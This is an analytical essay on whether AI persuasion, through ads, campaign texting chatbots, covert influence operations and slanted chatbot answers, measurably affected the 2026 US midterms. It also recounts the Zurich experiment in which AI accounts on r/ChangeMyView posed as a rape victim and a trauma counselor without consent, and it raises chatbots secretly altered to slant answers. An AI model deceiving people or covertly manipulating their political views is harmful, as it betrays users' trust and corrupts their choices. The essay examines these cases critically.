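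Poll errors are also too large for a modest effect to stand out. Polls have missed by an average of about 2.8 points since 1998. Suppose AI ads moved the result by half a point wherever they ran, while poll errors varied between races with a standard deviation of 3 points. An 80% chance of detecting that effect would require about 565 races with AI ads and 565 without. Americans elect only 435 House members and about 35 senators at a time. With 20 races of each kind, the effect would have to be at least 2.7 points for the same chance of detection.

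The midterms are therefore good evidence that AI ads did not produce a large late swing to Republicans. But we can't tell from them whether AI swayed half a percent of voters, or whether a different kind of AI persuasion would have worked better.

### Texts from a chatbot

Chatbots that text voters are closer to what researchers have tested. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns load these chatbots with approved material and let them hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia, used one because he wanted voters to feel heard, though he is "personally pretty against AI."

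The 1.7% response rate, which Tadepalli also takes from CBS News, seems ordinary for political texts. CMOtech reports that nearly 71,000 texts in another campaign drew a 2% response rate. The companies behind that campaign's software advertised a peak rate of 4.77% as nearly five times the industry standard, which implies a standard of about 1%.

A low response rate mostly reflects how people treat unsolicited political texts, rather than a failure of the chatbot's arguments, which few voters had seen. In almost all cases a human writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only when someone replies, according to a Republican strategist in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). One woman in Ohio told NPR that she received up to five such texts a day and was "super, super annoyed".

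Tadepalli reports that 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Vector Political, a texting company, gave NPR the same percentages for people who exchanged ten or more texts, which may take only a few minutes. It had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. None of these figures measures how many people changed their vote.

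### Covert influence operations

Governments that run secret propaganda have fewer scruples than campaigns and sometimes more time. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations that used ChatGPT. According to Tadepalli, the first report covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

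Scores that low mean the operations attracted no meaningful engagement from real audiences, but they don't show whether the posts would have persuaded people who read them. The first report dates from 2024, so it can't show what newer models could do.

More persuasive writing would not by itself bring an influence operation more readers. Suppose an operation used AI to write a false story and got a real newspaper to print it. The newspaper would supply the readers and much of the credibility, so the story's success would be weak evidence of AI's persuasive power.

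OpenAI can report only operations that use its models and that it catches. A skilled operator could use a downloadable model instead and never appear in the reports. Tadepalli also doubts that anyone has ever changed their mind because of an anonymous account with an AI's writing style. But people persuaded by such an account would probably think they had been talking to a human, so they couldn't tell us that an AI had changed their minds.

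### From ability to impact

An AI has to do much more than argue well to change an election. Its message must reach the right person, who has to notice it and be willing to talk. The AI then has to persuade that person, who must remain persuaded until election day and actually vote. Suppose a campaign texts a million people, with these made-up rates:

| Step | Share who get through | People left |
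|---|---|---|
| Reach: the text arrives at the right person's phone | 80% | 800,000 |
| Attention: the person reads it | 50% | 400,000 |
| Willingness: the person has a real conversation with the AI | 1% | 4,000 |
| Persuasion: the person switches to the AI's candidate | 10% | 400 |
| Memory: the person still supports the candidate on election day | 40% | 160 |
| Action: the person votes | 60% | 96 |

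The campaign gains 96 votes from a million texts. The AI persuades 400 people by the end of their conversations, but it would have persuaded 100,000 in an experiment where all million talked to it. The AI is equally persuasive in both cases. The results differ because most experiments recruit people who have already agreed to talk, so they skip the steps where a real campaign loses nearly everyone.

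In this example, even an AI that persuaded all 4,000 people who talked to it would gain the campaign only 960 votes. The campaign would gain as many with the ordinary AI if 10% of readers talked to it instead of 1%.

The 10% persuasion rate is high for an American election, since only about 4% of Americans switched in the study of voters in three countries. People who answer a campaign's texts may also differ from other voters. If most of them already support the candidate, the AI has few people to persuade.

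Simon thinks getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive. The best evidence comes from a Yale study that *Science* described in its August 2026 feature "Powers of Persuasion". According to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of the feature, the researchers used Facebook ads to offer people a small payment to discuss politics with an AI. Of the 8,000 people shown the ads, 73 (0.9%) exchanged at least two rounds of messages with it, which is close to Vector Political's rate of one conversation per hundred texts.

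Tadepalli argues that experiments also make the persuasion itself too easy. Volunteers give a long, dense conversation their full attention, probably don't hold their opinions very strongly, and trust the AI by default. If this is right, the persuasion rate would be lower outside experiments, even among people willing to talk.

### The price of a persuaded voter

AI makes persuasion itself almost free, but finding people to persuade still costs money. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that includes this cost. They combined survey experiments with a simulated campaign and found that AI would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. A million dollars would then persuade 13,000 to 21,000 voters with AI, compared with about 10,000 using traditional methods.

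This saving would be valuable to a campaign but far from revolutionary. It is an estimate from a simulation, and no real election has confirmed it. The result also depends on when a voter counts as persuaded. If each text in the earlier example costs 3 cents, the campaign pays $30,000, which is $75 for each of the 400 people persuaded by the end of the conversation but about $310 for each of the 96 votes.

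A low cost per vote also doesn't mean a campaign can win many votes. At the rates in the example, a campaign that texted all 5 million voters in a state would gain 480 votes. Texting them again would gain fewer, because the people most willing to talk would already have done so.

### When people start the conversation

The steps before persuasion are much easier if people come to the AI themselves, because someone who asks about a candidate is already paying attention and wants an answer. A Democratic-aligned firm estimates that chatbots get 650,000 questions about politics every week, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*.

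Suppose 100,000 voters ask a chatbot about a candidate in one week, and its slanted answers persuade 4% of them to switch sides. If they remember and act at the same rates as before, the candidate gains 960 votes. That is ten times as many as the million texts produced, although the chatbot is less than half as persuasive.

People also follow suggestions they didn't ask for. Huxiu describes an experiment in which an AI quietly recommended one of two books, and 68% of people chose it. If they would otherwise have been equally likely to choose either, the AI changed the choice of about 18 people in 100. A book choice is much easier to influence than a vote, but the participants hadn't come for a debate.

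A campaign can't easily use this route, because it doesn't control the chatbots people already trust. It can try to influence the sources those chatbots draw on, and companies now offer to help with this. The developer of a popular chatbot, or anyone who secretly altered it, could do far more. The midterm ads and text campaigns are therefore weak evidence about the AI persuaders with the best access to people. Some heavy users have also developed delusions that nobody intended, which suggests that chatbots can have strong effects on people who seek them out.

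### The Reddit experiment

The best-known evidence that AI can persuade people outside a laboratory comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters publicly award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly had AI models post comments there under false identities. Their draft paper reported that the AI earned deltas three to six times as often as human commenters.

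According to Linch, the AI accounts did better than 98% of real users. Linch compares this with an earlier OpenAI test, in which contractors rated the kind of arguments people post on the forum. GPT-4o, one of the models in the Reddit experiment, reached only about the 78th percentile in that test.

The researchers had not asked the forum's users or moderators for consent. Their AI claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. People discussing painful subjects gave time and sympathy to someone who didn't exist. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers gave up on publishing it.

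The result is impressive, but it doesn't mean that AI persuades people better than 98% of humans could. Many commenters on the forum make little effort, and the researchers didn't randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters. They also didn't check whether people still held their new views a month later. People can award a delta for an interesting point that changes only a small part of their opinion.

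The false identities make it hard to say what persuaded people. A rape victim's account of an assault is powerful evidence to most readers, and a human liar could have invented one too. The AI may have contributed mainly by inventing a suitable life story for each post, which most people would find laborious or shameful.

Linch argues that the deception makes the experiment more realistic, since anyone who used AI to cause serious harm would also lie. This is a good point, and it suggests that AI can persuade people other than paid volunteers in polite studies. But people who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked strangers to argue with them. The experiment shows that AI can persuade willing listeners outside a laboratory, but the Facebook ads and campaign texts show that persuaders rarely find such listeners.

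### Two explanations

Tadepalli and Simon believe that experiments exaggerate AI's power to persuade. Outside experiments, people ignore most messages, already hold opinions on what matters to them, and hear opposing views. The eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot fits this view, since even that much contact had very little effect on its users.

The other explanation is that persuaders have barely started using AI well. By July, the texting company Convos had worked with about 50 campaigns in 2026, up from ten the year before, according to NPR. Republican strategists told Javaid after the midterms that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads. Their heavy defeat gave them a reason to say so, but the spending supports them, since most of the known money went to AI pictures rather than conversations.

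Javaid (2026) also says in *Postmortem of AI ads* that data from this election will help AI companies target future ads to very specific audiences. That is a weaker reason to expect better results, because personalization has done little to increase persuasion in most political experiments.

AI may also have had effects that nobody could detect. In the example with a million texts, the AI persuades only 400 people, or 0.04% of those texted. To detect this by surveying people who got the texts and people who didn't, a campaign would need about 25 million people in each group. But if it waited until people replied, then randomly assigned them to either the persuasive AI or one that only collected their opinions, it would need about 400 per group to detect a 10-point effect. Campaigns could already do this, since a company like Vector Political has tens of thousands of conversations a year.

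If Tadepalli and Simon are right, such trials will find that each conversation persuades people much less than it does in experiments. Newer models will continue to be better than older ones at persuading paid volunteers, but about 1% of people will still be willing to talk to a campaign's AI in 2028, and the cost of each vote will hardly fall. Better AI writing will do little to help covert operations find an audience.

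If slow adoption is the main reason, the effects should grow as campaigns shift money from AI videos to AI conversations, even without better models. They should appear first in local races and referendums, where voters have heard little from either side. A conversation should also persuade someone who replied to a text about as much as it persuades a paid participant in an experiment.

Both explanations could be partly right. AI might persuade people who reply to a text almost as well as it persuades volunteers, while 99% of voters still ignore the text. Campaigns would then gain little from a more persuasive AI unless it was also better at getting people to reply. A company whose chatbot already answers millions of people every day wouldn't have trouble getting people to talk to it.
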